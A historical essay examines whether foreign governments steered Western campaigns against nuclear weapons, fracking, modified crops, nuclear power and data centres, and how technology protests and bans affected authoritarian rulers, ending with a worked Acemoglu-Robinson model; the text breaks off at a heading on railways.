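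Verification mattered much more to whether voters and legislators would support restraint. American politicians accepted a ban on nuclear tests they could detect but fought for decades over whether to ban the rest. A democracy that discovers it has been deceived may refuse the next agreement even if the deception did it little harm. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, Kennedy vowed in 1962 never to offer another uninspected moratorium. Authoritarian governments can more easily prepare a breach without newspapers or legislatures finding out, as the Soviet Union did before the 1961 tests and again with Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program.

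The size of the lead also matters. The United States could withstand a surprise in 1961 because it was far ahead, and Gorbachev could stop testing for nineteen months because neither side's deterrent depended on the next test. In a close race over a weapon that might decide a war, a delay of the same length could be much more dangerous, but none of these cases tested that. The closest is the battleship race of 1921, when the three leading navies would stop only if they all did.

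## Have authoritarian governments steered Western campaigns against technologies?

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests in 1985 was an open appeal to Western public opinion. Soviet agencies had been trying for years to sway that public covertly, through active measures.

It is usually easier to prove that a foreign government tried to influence a campaign than that it had an effect, and a result that suits the government may have another cause. Accusers often prove the attempt and assume the effect. Defenders point out that the protesters are sincere, but that doesn't rule out foreign influence, because a sincere movement can still have a paid organiser.

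### The neutron bomb

In June 1977 the *Washington Post* revealed that the United States planned to produce a warhead that would release more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. It was meant to kill Soviet tank crews in West Germany with less damage to nearby towns. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called the idea a perversion of human thinking. Soviet media and the World Peace Council, the largest Soviet front organisation, took up the subject within weeks. In the Netherlands, a petition that Dutch Communists had helped start collected more than a million signatures.

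President Jimmy Carter did not want to build the neutron bomb unless European governments publicly agreed to deploy it, and they were reluctant. In April 1978 he postponed production, which dismayed the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who had been trying to win his own Social Democrats over to the weapon. A Hungarian party official later described the campaign against the bomb as one of the most successful since the Second World War.

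The postponement suited Moscow, and the Soviet campaign made the protest bigger and louder, but nobody has shown that the campaign was decisive. An American newspaper had started the argument, many West German Social Democrats needed no prompting to object, and Carter had doubts of his own. The postponement ended in 1981, when Reagan ordered production, though the warheads stayed in the United States.

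### The missiles in Europe

From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any Western European capital. In December 1979 NATO responded by deciding to station 572 American missiles in five countries from late 1983, and meanwhile to offer talks on limiting such missiles on both sides. The most contentious were the 108 Pershing IIs, which were meant for West Germany and could hit Soviet targets within minutes.

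Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and more than a million protested across West Germany in October 1983. The best-known petition, the Krefeld Appeal of 1980, asked the West German government to withdraw its consent to the American missiles but made no demand about the Soviet ones. Its organisers claimed more than four million signatures.

#### What the archives show

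One of those organisers, Josef Weber, belonged to the German Peace Union, a small party that East Germany secretly financed. East Germany also gave tens of millions of marks a year to the larger German Communist Party, whose members did much of the work of booking halls, printing leaflets and sitting on committees. When East Germany's rulers fell in late 1989, the money stopped, and the German Peace Union had to dismiss its staff almost at once.

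Generals for Peace brought together retired NATO generals and admirals who opposed the new missiles. Their rank impressed audiences that would have ignored a Communist. After 1990, former East German intelligence officers said that Gerhard Kade, the academic who organised the group, had worked with them and with the KGB. Markus Wolf, who had run East Germany's foreign intelligence service, said the service had helped set up the group and paid it about 100,000 marks a year. Most of the retired officers seem not to have known this. One of them, Gert Bastian, later left because the group was too favourable to Moscow.

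Historians disagree about how much effect the campaign had. Gerhard Wettig, who worked from Soviet and East German records, argued that Moscow did much to shape the movement. Holger Nehring and Benjamin Ziemann replied in *Do All Paths Lead to Moscow?* (2012) that such records mainly show what officials hoped to achieve, and that Communist functionaries had an incentive to claim credit for crowds they hadn't gathered. Nehring and Ziemann are more convincing about the movement's size, because Protestant parishes, the new Green party and eventually most of the Social Democrats opposed the missiles, and East Germany controlled none of them. But the one-sided wording of the Krefeld Appeal, which several million people signed, is difficult to explain without the influence of its Communist organisers.

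The Soviet Union failed to keep the missiles out of West Germany. In March 1983, West German voters kept in office a government that supported deployment. Parliament approved it that November, and the first Pershings arrived within days.

### The American freeze

The American movement began with a short 1980 paper, "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", by the defence researcher Randall Forsberg. As described in *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*, it proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as a first step towards cutting their arsenals. Each had enough to destroy the other many times over, and new, more accurate weapons might tempt one side to strike first. Supporters thought a complete stop would be easier to verify than a complicated set of limits.

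On 12 June 1982, one of the largest political demonstrations in American history took place in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. Crowd estimates range from 500,000 to the million given in the Nautilus Institute's *Freeze* (2012). That August, a freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives by two votes. In November, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had them on the ballot. The House passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but only after amendments had loosened it, and within weeks it voted to fund the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

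#### Reagan's accusation

In October 1982, *Reader's Digest* published *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, a widely read article by the journalist John Barron. Barron accepted that most supporters of the nuclear freeze were patriotic and sensible, but alleged that the KGB had manipulated their movement to an amazing degree. When reporters asked President Reagan on 11 November for evidence of foreign involvement, he said there was plenty. He called most supporters sincere, but said there was no question about "foreign agents that were sent to help instigate" the movement and keep it going. *The KGB and the Nuclear Freeze*, an article defending the charge, cited Barron, State Department pamphlets and an essay by the exiled Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky.

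By then the House intelligence committee had already questioned the FBI in closed hearings. A White House memo to Reagan, in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982), includes extracts from the testimony. Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of intelligence, said that the KGB secretly passed money to the American Communist Party and had told its contacts to join in planning demonstrations. He also said that Communist groups had played a significant part in organising the June rally, but he would not credit them with the turnout. Reagan's staff thought the testimony supported the president. It supports the claim of foreign involvement, but O'Malley did not say that foreign agents had created the movement.

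The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, announced that the hearings provided no evidence that the Soviets directly managed or manipulated the freeze movement. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983), objected that even severe critics had never said Communists were responsible for the crowd. The newspaper complained that Communists had turned the protest against Washington alone, and said its writers had seen no banner about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan.

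The FBI's fullest public account is in a report that Bill Young, a Republican congressman, had printed in the Congressional Record (1983). The US Peace Council, the American branch of the World Peace Council, had at least one seat on the rally's executive committee, and one of its officials organised the logistics. Its representatives wanted the rally to criticise only American weapons. Other committee members resisted, and the committee settled on a text that addressed every nuclear government but put its "primary focus" on the United States. A *Pravda* correspondent was pleased to report seeing no anti-Soviet placards in seven hours.

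This is good evidence that people who took Soviet money and instructions influenced the wording of one large event, but weaker evidence about the freeze movement itself. The rally had more than a hundred national sponsors, and the committee had a plausible reason of its own for its choice, since the Soviet Union had already endorsed a mutual freeze and the demonstrators were trying to change American policy. The FBI concluded that the Soviets neither dominated nor controlled the movement. It added that a Soviet influence campaign could succeed without control, and quoted an earlier intelligence memorandum saying that when a movement's aims coincide with Soviet ones, the exact contribution of active measures is "impossible to determine objectively".

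Reagan also objected that the Soviet Union was ahead, so a freeze would preserve its lead. The Soviet Union did lead in medium-range missiles in Europe and in large land-based missiles, but the United States had better submarines and bombers. A freeze would also have stopped new weapons on both sides. Soviet leaders endorsed it because it would have harmed them less than the American programme it would have stopped. Their motive is a reason to examine the terms, but it isn't evidence of who thought of the idea.

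### The protesters Moscow disliked

Part of the Western movement was a nuisance to the Soviet government. In April 1980 the historian E. P. Thompson, the researcher Mary Kaldor and others in Britain launched the appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament, or END. The appeal called for removing nuclear weapons, including the SS-20s, from all of Europe, "from Poland to Portugal", and held the leaders of both blocs responsible for the arms race. Its supporters promised to work with citizens in the East who did not speak for their governments.

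The official Soviet Peace Committee refused to attend END's convention in West Berlin in May 1983. Its chairman, Yuri Zhukov, complained in a letter that the organisers held East and West equally responsible and wanted both to withdraw their weapons. The FBI report mentions the letter and adds that East Germany arrested twelve pacifists who had asked for permission to go. In Moscow, the authorities confined a founder of an independent peace group to a psychiatric hospital. That same May, police in East Berlin detained Petra Kelly of the West German Greens and Bastian, who was still one of the Generals for Peace, after they unfurled a banner there. Bastian's protest shows that membership of a covertly funded group can reveal little about what a person will do.

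Charter 77, a group of Czechoslovak dissidents who demanded that their government respect human rights, was at first wary of Western peace activists because its members had heard the word "peace" all their lives in official slogans. Václav Havel argued in his essay *Anatomy of a Reticence* (1985) that a state that did not respect its own citizens would not be a reliable partner for anyone else, so disarmament without civil rights would not bring real peace. Many in END came to agree. Charter 77 addressed its Prague Appeal of March 1985 to the END convention in Amsterdam, calling for the withdrawal of foreign troops and raising the forbidden question of German unification.

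These contacts gave dissidents publicity abroad, which sometimes offered a little protection. In 1989 Havel became president of Czechoslovakia, and Jiří Dienstbier, who had also signed the charter, became foreign minister. END can't be credited with bringing this about, but its members had spent the 1980s helping people the Soviet bloc was trying to silence, which is hard to explain if the peace movement was a Soviet instrument.

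### Did the protests help or hinder the 1987 treaty?

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. Moscow refused. When the Pershings arrived two years later, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Gorbachev eventually accepted much the same deal, and the treaty of December 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

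Jeffrey Herf, in *War by Other Means* (1991), credits the governments that held firm. He argues that the Soviet Union was exploiting the openness of West German politics, and that NATO would have had no missiles to trade if the protesters had won. The protests may also have delayed a bargain, because Soviet negotiators had little reason to make concessions while they thought the West German parliament might block the Pershings anyway. In 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but neither government accepted it.

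According to Thomas Risse-Kappen, the proposal Gorbachev eventually accepted, to abolish the missiles altogether, had been circulating among West German Social Democrats and peace groups. Reagan's government adopted it partly to calm European opinion, and some officials in Washington liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse. Without the protests, NATO would probably have asked for a limit on missiles instead.

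Evidence from the United States is similar. According to a newspaper report of 31 March 1982, in a collection issued by the Congressional Reference Division, Reagan's promise that evening of dramatic cuts in nuclear weapons was meant to stem the drive for a freeze. Talks on long-range weapons opened in June. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) finds that protest led the administration to negotiate sooner than it otherwise would have. This was a limited achievement, since a government can open talks to quieten its critics without wanting an agreement, and these talks produced none for years.

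The historian Lawrence Wittner makes the broadest claim for the movement, that it both restrained Reagan and persuaded Gorbachev. He quotes Gorbachev acknowledging a debt to Western doctors, scientists and antiwar groups, although a Soviet leader had good reasons to flatter them. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces the influence more closely. American and European scientists knew a few Soviet colleagues with access to the leadership, and in a centralised state an idea could quickly become policy once the leader liked it. Gorbachev had insisted that any missile treaty also limit Reagan's planned missile defences. Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, argued that those defences would be easy to overcome. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition, and the treaty followed within ten months.

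Herf is probably right that the deployment was necessary, since it is hard to see why even Gorbachev would have destroyed so many missiles if the West had none to give up in return. But the treaty also depended on the proposal of its eventual terms, which the protesters had helped bring about, and on Gorbachev himself, whom neither Reagan nor the protesters had put in power.

### Later claims about Russia

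Russia sells gas, grain and nuclear reactors, so its government has a stake in other countries' energy and farming policies. Since about 2010 politicians in Europe and America have accused it of backing campaigns against shale gas, genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

#### Shale gas

Companies extract shale gas by fracking, which means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to crack it. In June 2014 NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said allies had reported that Russia was actively engaging with environmental groups opposed to shale gas, in order to keep Europe dependent on Russian supplies. He gave no details, and NATO described the remark as his personal view. Officials in Romania and Lithuania voiced the same suspicion to the *New York Times* that year, but produced no proof of payments.

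Russian propaganda on the subject is well documented. American intelligence agencies reported in January 2017 that the state broadcaster RT had run programmes against fracking, probably because the Russian government feared for the profits of Gazprom, its gas company. The House science committee's Republican staff later counted about 9,100 social media posts on American energy and environmental issues that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had published between 2015 and 2017. Some supported pipelines and fossil fuels. Two congressmen alleged that Russian money had reached American environmental groups through a company in Bermuda. The company denied it, and nobody has published evidence of the payments.

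Domestic causes explain most of the restrictions. France banned fracking in 2011 after protests in the rural south, and the ban was politically easier because the country had little gas industry. England stopped fracking in 2019 after a well near Blackpool set off a series of earth tremors. Bulgaria's 2012 ban is the most suspicious case, since the country bought nearly all its gas from Russia, but its protesters also had ordinary fears about water and farmland. Poland's government welcomed drilling companies, but they left after their wells produced disappointing results. In the United States, where the troll farm was most active, gas production rose to record levels.

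#### Modified crops

Shawn Dorius and Carolyn Lawrence-Dill of Iowa State University compared online coverage of genetically modified crops in 2018. The Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik had published more articles mentioning these crops than five large American news organisations combined, and most of the Russian articles were hostile. A commercial motive is plausible, because Russia exports grain and promotes its own food as natural.

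But European approvals stopped in 1998 and resumed in 2004, a year before RT existed. Mad cow disease and the Green parties are enough to explain the halt. Russian coverage may have hardened some people's opinions since then, but Dorius and Lawrence-Dill measured only what the outlets published, not its effect on readers.

#### Germany's nuclear exit

The German campaign against nuclear power began with farmers and winegrowers who occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, in 1975. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Social Democrats backed closing the country's reactors. Governing with the Greens, they negotiated a phase-out with the electricity companies in 2000 and made it law in 2002. Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, with regional elections approaching.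 Parliament approved the new exit by 513 votes to 79. The last three reactors shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

No archive or investigation has shown that Moscow created or directed this movement. The Soviet Union was proud of its reactors and had built several in East Germany, where the police harassed critics of the reactors. Russia still exports reactors and nuclear fuel, so it would lose some business if other countries gave up nuclear power as Germany did.

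Russian influence on German gas policy is much better documented. Gerhard Schröder, the chancellor who had signed the nuclear phase-out, backed the Nord Stream pipeline from Russia in 2005 and took a senior post with the pipeline company soon after leaving office. In 2021 the state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern set up a climate protection foundation that also helped complete a second pipeline despite American sanctions. A Gazprom subsidiary gave the foundation 20 million euros, a hundred times the state's own contribution, to help get the pipeline built rather than to oppose a technology.

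Germany's nuclear exit probably helped Gazprom less than people assume. By 2021 Russia supplied about half of Germany's gas, but most of that gas went to heating and industry, where nuclear power is a poor substitute. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear output up to 2017. Keeping the reactors would have eased the 2022 shortage somewhat. Germany depended on Russian gas mainly because governments and companies had chosen for decades to buy it, since they found it cheap.

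### Data centres in 2025 and 2026

Evidence of foreign interference in the American dispute over data centres appeared in June 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and produced comments and cartoons blaming data centres for high electricity prices. Most of the posts drew little or no reaction, and OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category on a scale of how far influence operations spread.

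Two months later the social network X reported a suspected Chinese network of 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about data centres, according to Walker's *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The security firm Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, about four a day. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) also describes a Russian operation that forged news stories, but these were about a data centre in Armenia. Facebook groups with names like "Life in Oklahoma", run from Bangladesh, spread AI-generated pictures, but Alethea does not connect the groups to any government.

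Much of the foreign material was true, or at least came from respectable American sources. Richards (2026) found in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that nearly all of Alethea's examples repeated or translated work by American journalists and researchers. Alethea agreed that foreign actors often don't need to invent anything. It also told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise would be dishonest, although it warns in its analysis of stalled permits and abandoned projects.

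There is much less evidence for claims that China pays local opponents. KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, spoke of "foreign-sourced dark money" in May. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a vast data centre planned in Utah, said there was irrefutable proof that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government. He later admitted having no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. According to a *Washington Post* report relayed by The Insider, a Russian news site, O'Leary had spoken of hundreds of millions of dollars, but his team could identify only tens of thousands that might be foreign. Think-tank reports of a coordinated campaign based this claim largely on grants to American environmental groups from foreign donors rather than foreign governments.

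The most substantial lead concerns Neville Singham, a wealthy American in Shanghai whose money supports several far-left groups in the United States. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) describes him as aligned with the Chinese Communist Party and accepts that some of these groups have campaigned against data centres, successfully in one or two places. Singham has denied taking instructions from any government. Even if those campaigns succeeded because of his money, they are a very small part of a national movement.

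Many of the people making or rejecting these accusations have something to gain. OpenAI needs data centres, and so do the AI businesses of Elon Musk, who owns X. Alethea sells protection against influence campaigns. A larger threat would have suited OpenAI better, so its finding that the Chinese posts failed is more convincing. Global Times' *OpenAI's China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence* dismisses the whole affair as American scapegoating, as one would expect from a Chinese state newspaper. It also quotes Darren Linvill, who tracks influence campaigns at Clemson University, as saying that researchers there hadn't found much.

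Public opinion had turned against data centres before most of these posts came to light. A Gallup poll of March 2026, cited in *Whose AI?* (Roth 2026), found that 71 per cent of Americans, including 63 per cent of Republicans, would oppose a data centre in their area, while only 53 per cent would oppose a nuclear power station. People had seen their electricity bills rise and read about it in their own newspapers.

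China does have a motive, and has done something similar before. In 2022 a network of fake accounts attacked the Australian company Lynas over its planned rare earth processing plant in Texas. China dominates the rare earth industry, which supplies metals for magnets and electronics. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, treats the newer posts as a serious attempt to stop a rival from building. Larger attempts may follow, and some may already be under way undetected.

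No one has published comparable evidence of a foreign government's involvement in campaigns to pause the development of AI itself, rather than the construction of data centers. The closest case in OpenAI's report is a set of fake accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. Their operators were trying to damage an American company's reputation and did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

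## Do technology bans inside authoritarian states weaken or protect the rulers?

In an authoritarian state, people who are forbidden to form a party or criticise the leadership can sometimes still object to a reactor or a dam. Their campaign can threaten the rulers, whether or not a foreign government takes an interest. Rulers also ban technologies on their own initiative, usually because they fear what people would do with them.

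The effect on the rulers depends mainly on who imposes the ban and whether people are allowed to organise around it. Citizens who forced a halt through their own organisation sometimes went on to challenge the government. Officials who gave in quickly and then broke up the protest usually lost only the project. A ruler's own ban may delay a challenge but does not reliably prevent one.

### Reactors and independence in the Soviet Union

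The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and Soviet officials at first concealed the accident. As Gorbachev loosened censorship over the next two years, pollution and radiation were among the first subjects people could debate in public. Dawson (1996) argues in *Eco-Nationalism* that the anti-nuclear movement of those years was mainly a surrogate for nationalism.

Until about 1988, Lithuanians and Armenians who openly demanded independence risked prison, but they could make many of the same points by complaining about a nuclear reactor as a public health problem. Ministries in Moscow had chosen the sites and ran the plants, often with Russian-speaking workers from elsewhere, so a demand for local control over a reactor was also a demand for self-government.

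Later events offer a test of Dawson's argument. If opposition to the reactors was mostly a stand-in for demands for independence, it should have faded once people could make those demands directly. If people mainly feared radiation, they should have kept opposing the reactors under their own governments.

#### Lithuania

The Ignalina nuclear plant in eastern Lithuania had two Chernobyl-type reactors and a third under construction. In 1988 green groups campaigned against the third reactor together with Sąjūdis, a new reform movement that soon began to seek independence. The Soviet government suspended construction that year, and in September thousands of people joined hands around the plant. Sąjūdis won most of Lithuania's seats in the Soviet elections of March 1989. A year later, the republic's newly elected parliament declared independence.

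Moscow responded in April 1990 by cutting off Lithuania's oil and most of its gas, and the Ignalina nuclear plant became one of the country's few secure sources of energy. In 1993 it produced nearly nine-tenths of Lithuania's electricity. The European Union later made its closure a condition of membership. *The country of mountains of black ash* (Baltic Worlds, 2008) records that a majority voted in an October 2008 referendum to keep the plant running. Turnout fell just short of the level needed for the result to count, and the last reactor shut at the end of 2009.

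This roughly fits Dawson's argument, but some Lithuanians still worried about nuclear power. In 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, nearly two-thirds of voters rejected a proposed new plant in an advisory referendum. Researchers who have interviewed founders of the Lithuanian green movement also object that Dawson treats very different groups as one, when some of those groups had environmental aims from the start.

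#### Armenia and Ukraine

Armenia's Metsamor nuclear plant has two reactors about 30 kilometres from the capital, Yerevan, in a region prone to earthquakes. In October 1987 a few thousand people marched in Yerevan against the plant and a polluting chemical works. The next day a smaller crowd demanded that Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region of Azerbaijan, become part of Armenia. By February 1988 hundreds of thousands were demonstrating over Karabakh.

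That December an earthquake killed at least 25,000 people in the north of the republic. It did not damage the reactors, but the authorities had shut both down by March 1989.

Armenia became independent in 1991, during a war over Karabakh. Azerbaijan had cut its gas and rail links, and saboteurs repeatedly blew up the remaining pipeline, which ran through Georgia. For several winters most homes had electricity for only an hour or two a day, and people cut down the trees in city parks for firewood. The new government, whose leaders had risen to prominence in the Karabakh movement, restarted one reactor in November 1995 with Russian help. Few people protested, and the reactor is still running.

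The restart supports Dawson's claim that the movement largely disappeared with the Soviet Union, but it is not conclusive, because people who are freezing will accept a danger they would otherwise refuse. Similarly, Ukraine's parliament declared a five-year moratorium on new reactors in August 1990, and the same parliament lifted it early, in October 1993, because the country was short of fuel. According to Forum for Ukrainian Studies' *The new path of Ukrainian eco-nationalism*, the Green Party that grew out of the movement won less than 1 per cent of the vote in parliamentary elections between 2002 and 2014.

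Russia is harder for Dawson to explain, since Russians had no foreign ruler to expel. In 1990 voters in Voronezh overwhelmingly rejected a nuclear heating plant that was already half built. Dawson allows for regional and local resentment of Moscow as well as nationalism. This covers cases like Voronezh but makes the argument harder to disprove. The simplest reading is that people had both safety and political motives. Fear of another Chernobyl led them to organise, and the organisations they formed soon had larger aims.

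The anti-nuclear campaigns were only a small part of what ended Soviet rule. They gave people practice in organising and showed that Moscow could back down. But Gorbachev's decision to allow contested elections gave the campaigners a way to use that experience to win power.

### Nevada-Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan, between 1949 and 1989. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground tests there. Olzhas Suleimenov, a well-known poet who headed the republic's writers' union, was running for the new Soviet parliament. He used a live television slot to talk about the leaks and invite viewers to a meeting. On 28 February about 5,000 people came to the writers' union in Alma-Ata, then the capital, and founded a movement to close the site. They called it Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet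 test sites, and more than a million people signed its petition.

Nuclear testing was a much safer subject for protest than Kazakh nationalism. In December 1986, troops and police had violently put down demonstrations in Alma-Ata after Moscow chose a Russian from outside the republic to lead it. The tests had harmed both Russians and Kazakhs, and the movement recruited from both groups. Suleimenov was also a member of the establishment, so local officials could join without seeming disloyal.

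The movement got results quickly. The military had planned 18 tests at Semipalatinsk in 1989 but carried out only seven, the last on 19 October. On 29 August 1991, a week after the failed coup against Gorbachev, the republic's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site by decree. Few other popular movements have stopped a superpower's weapons programme at its main site, and this one did so under a one-party government.

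The campaign against nuclear testing weakened the Soviet government, but it did not make Kazakhstan democratic, and it gave the next authoritarian government a popular cause. Kazakhstan was the last Soviet republic to declare independence, in December 1991, and Nazarbayev then ruled it for more than 27 years without a free election. Suleimenov led a political party for a time and looked like a possible rival, until Nazarbayev sent him to Rome as ambassador in 1995. The closure of the test site became one of Nazarbayev's proudest achievements, and at Kazakhstan's suggestion the United Nations now marks 29 August as a day against nuclear tests.

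Kazakhstan's public has kept little control over nuclear decisions. In October 2024 the government held a referendum on building a nuclear power station, and the official result was 71 per cent in favour. Police had detained several opponents of the plan in the days before the vote. The government later chose Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, to lead the construction.

### The Nagymaros dam

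In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build two dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia and at Nagymaros, north of Budapest. János Vargha, a Hungarian biologist and journalist, wrote about the danger to drinking water and wetlands until editors stopped publishing his articles on it. In 1984 he helped found the Danube Circle, which collected about 10,000 signatures although it had no legal status. Police broke up a protest walk in February 1986.

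Later that year Austria agreed to finance most of the Hungarian dam. Austrian companies would get much of the building work, and Hungary would repay the loans in electricity. Austrian protesters had stopped a dam on their own stretch of the Danube in December 1984, so part of the attraction of building in Hungary was that protest was harder there.

By 1988 protest was becoming easier in Hungary. On 12 September about 30,000 people marched to the parliament in Budapest against the Nagymaros dam. The next month, deputies voted by a large majority to continue building it, and more than 100,000 people then signed a petition for a referendum. In May 1989 the reformist prime minister, Miklós Németh, suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October parliament abandoned the dam. The Communists lost a free election the following spring.

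The dam was a useful target for the opposition because people who disagreed about socialism could agree that it was ugly and expensive. The vote of October 1988 also forced deputies to defend the dam in public. But the ruling party was already dividing, the country was deeply in debt and Gorbachev had made clear that he would not rescue unpopular governments. Németh's faction gained from stopping a project that its conservative rivals had championed. Hungary's Green Party won less than 1 per cent of the vote in 1990, which suggests that people who opposed the dam were often opposing the whole system, much as Dawson found with Soviet reactors.

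Slovakia finished the works at Gabčíkovo despite Hungary's halt, and in October 1992 it diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had no right to abandon the project, but it also ruled against Slovakia for putting the diversion into operation.

### Chemical and nuclear-fuel plants in China

Chinese protesters have stopped more projects than the Hungarians did, but without any comparable effect on the government. In 2007 a company planned to build a factory in the coastal city of Xiamen that would make paraxylene (PX), a chemical used in polyester. An anonymous text message warning of the danger spread to huge numbers of phones, and on 1 June thousands of people marched through the city centre, calling it a stroll. Officials suspended the project and later moved it to a poorer district down the coast, where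 there was a large explosion at the plant in 2015.

People in other cities copied the Xiamen protests. In August 2011 tens of thousands of people in Dalian demanded the closure of a PX plant that was already operating. The city promised that day to shut it, but it was reportedly producing again within months. Ningbo dropped a PX project in October 2012 after several days of demonstrations.

Plans for nuclear fuel plants caused similar trouble. In July 2013 about a thousand people marched in Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, against a uranium-processing complex worth 37 billion yuan (about $6 billion). The local government cancelled the project the next day. In August 2016 thousands of people in Lianyungang protested for several days against a possible plant for reprocessing used reactor fuel, and the city suspended its plans.

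China has kept building chemical plants and reactors faster than any other country, so these victories moved projects more than they reduced their number. The campaigns also left almost no organisations behind. Participants avoided naming leaders because the police looked for them afterwards, and nobody could form a national association to link campaigners in Xiamen and Dalian. Chinese campaigners can at most help to get one plant moved, and cannot stand for parliament as Soviet campaigners could in 1989.

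#### Do the concessions make the regime stronger?

Several political scientists think an authoritarian government can benefit from tolerating small protests about local grievances. Peter Lorentzen argued in 2013 that, without a free press or elections, these protests help the government learn which officials are causing anger before it spreads. The central leadership can then punish a mayor and appear to be on the public's side.

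Research on Chinese censorship fits this account. Also in 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left harsh criticism of officials online but removed posts about events where people were gathering or might gather, even when the posts supported the government. The censors were apparently trying to stop people from organising more than from complaining.

A serious objection to this view is that people elsewhere learn from every concession that a large enough crowd can win. There is a Chinese saying that a big disturbance brings a big solution. The succession of PX protests between 2007 and 2014 suggests that people were learning from one another. Officials also lost investment, and some began to choose sites by how likely the neighbours were to resist.

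So far the concessions have probably helped the regime more than harmed it, since none of the campaigns turned into a challenge to the central leadership. The authorities have been warier where an environmental grievance overlaps with a national one. In May 2011 a coal truck in Inner Mongolia killed Mergen, a Mongolian herder who was trying to keep the trucks off his pasture. The government quickly condemned the driver to death and promised to regulate mining, but it also sealed off campuses and sent large numbers of police into the streets. It seems to have feared the same danger that Dawson found in Lithuania.

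### When rulers do the blocking

Authoritarian governments have also stopped technologies that few of their subjects opposed, even though rulers could collect more tax from a richer country. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains this with a mathematical model whose central mechanism is called the political replacement effect. New technologies and institutions enrich new groups and unsettle old arrangements, so a ruler who allows them may lose power before collecting the extra tax.

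This differs from Stigler's account, in which industries block competitors to protect their income. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a group that keeps political power can always take a share of the new wealth, even if its old business suffers. British landowners accepted industry even though it lowered the value of their land. A ruler who loses power can't rely on getting a share, because nobody can credibly promise to keep compensating a ruler after he is deposed.

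#### The model step by step

1. The ruler decides whether to allow a new technology. Allowing it costs nothing and multiplies the country's output by α, a number greater than 1.
2. Chance determines how costly it would be for citizens to replace the ruler. On average this cost is μ if the ruler has allowed the technology and γμ if not. The number μ measures the ruler's advantage over a challenger. The number γ is at least 1 and measures how much of that advantage the change destroys.
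3. Citizens decide whether to replace the ruler. They know that any newcomer would allow the technology, so a ruler who has blocked it gives them an extra reason to act.
4. Whoever is in power collects taxes, which are a fixed share of output.

The random part of the cost is spread evenly over a range of width 1. The ruler's chance of surviving is therefore ½ + μ after allowing the technology and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after blocking it, where α − 1 is what citizens could gain by replacing the ruler. Both chances are limited to between 0 and 1. The ruler allows the technology if α times the first chance is at least the second.

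Suppose allowing the technology would raise output by 10 per cent and halve the ruler's advantage, so α is 1.1 and γ is 2. The table compares three rulers, and its last two columns give the value of each choice on a scale where certain survival at today's output is 1.

| Ruler's position | Survival if the ruler blocks | Survival if the ruler allows | Value of blocking | Value of allowing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
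| No advantage (μ = 0) | 40% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Some advantage (μ = 0.3) | 100% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Strong advantage (μ = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The ruler with no advantage needs growth to survive, and the strongest ruler can benefit from it without risk. Only the ruler in the middle, who is safe for now but would have a one-in-five chance of losing everything after the change, blocks the technology. With these numbers, blocking benefits the ruler when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41.

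In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, a ruler who draws a large income from old sources, such as land worked by serfs, is also more likely to block new technology, having more to lose. An educated workforce makes the technology more profitable and blocking less likely. So does a dangerous neighbour, because a backward country is easier to invade. Japan's rulers had restricted foreign trade for two centuries, but an American fleet arrived in 1853, and within a generation the country was industrialising as fast as it could.

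#### Railways in Russia and Austria

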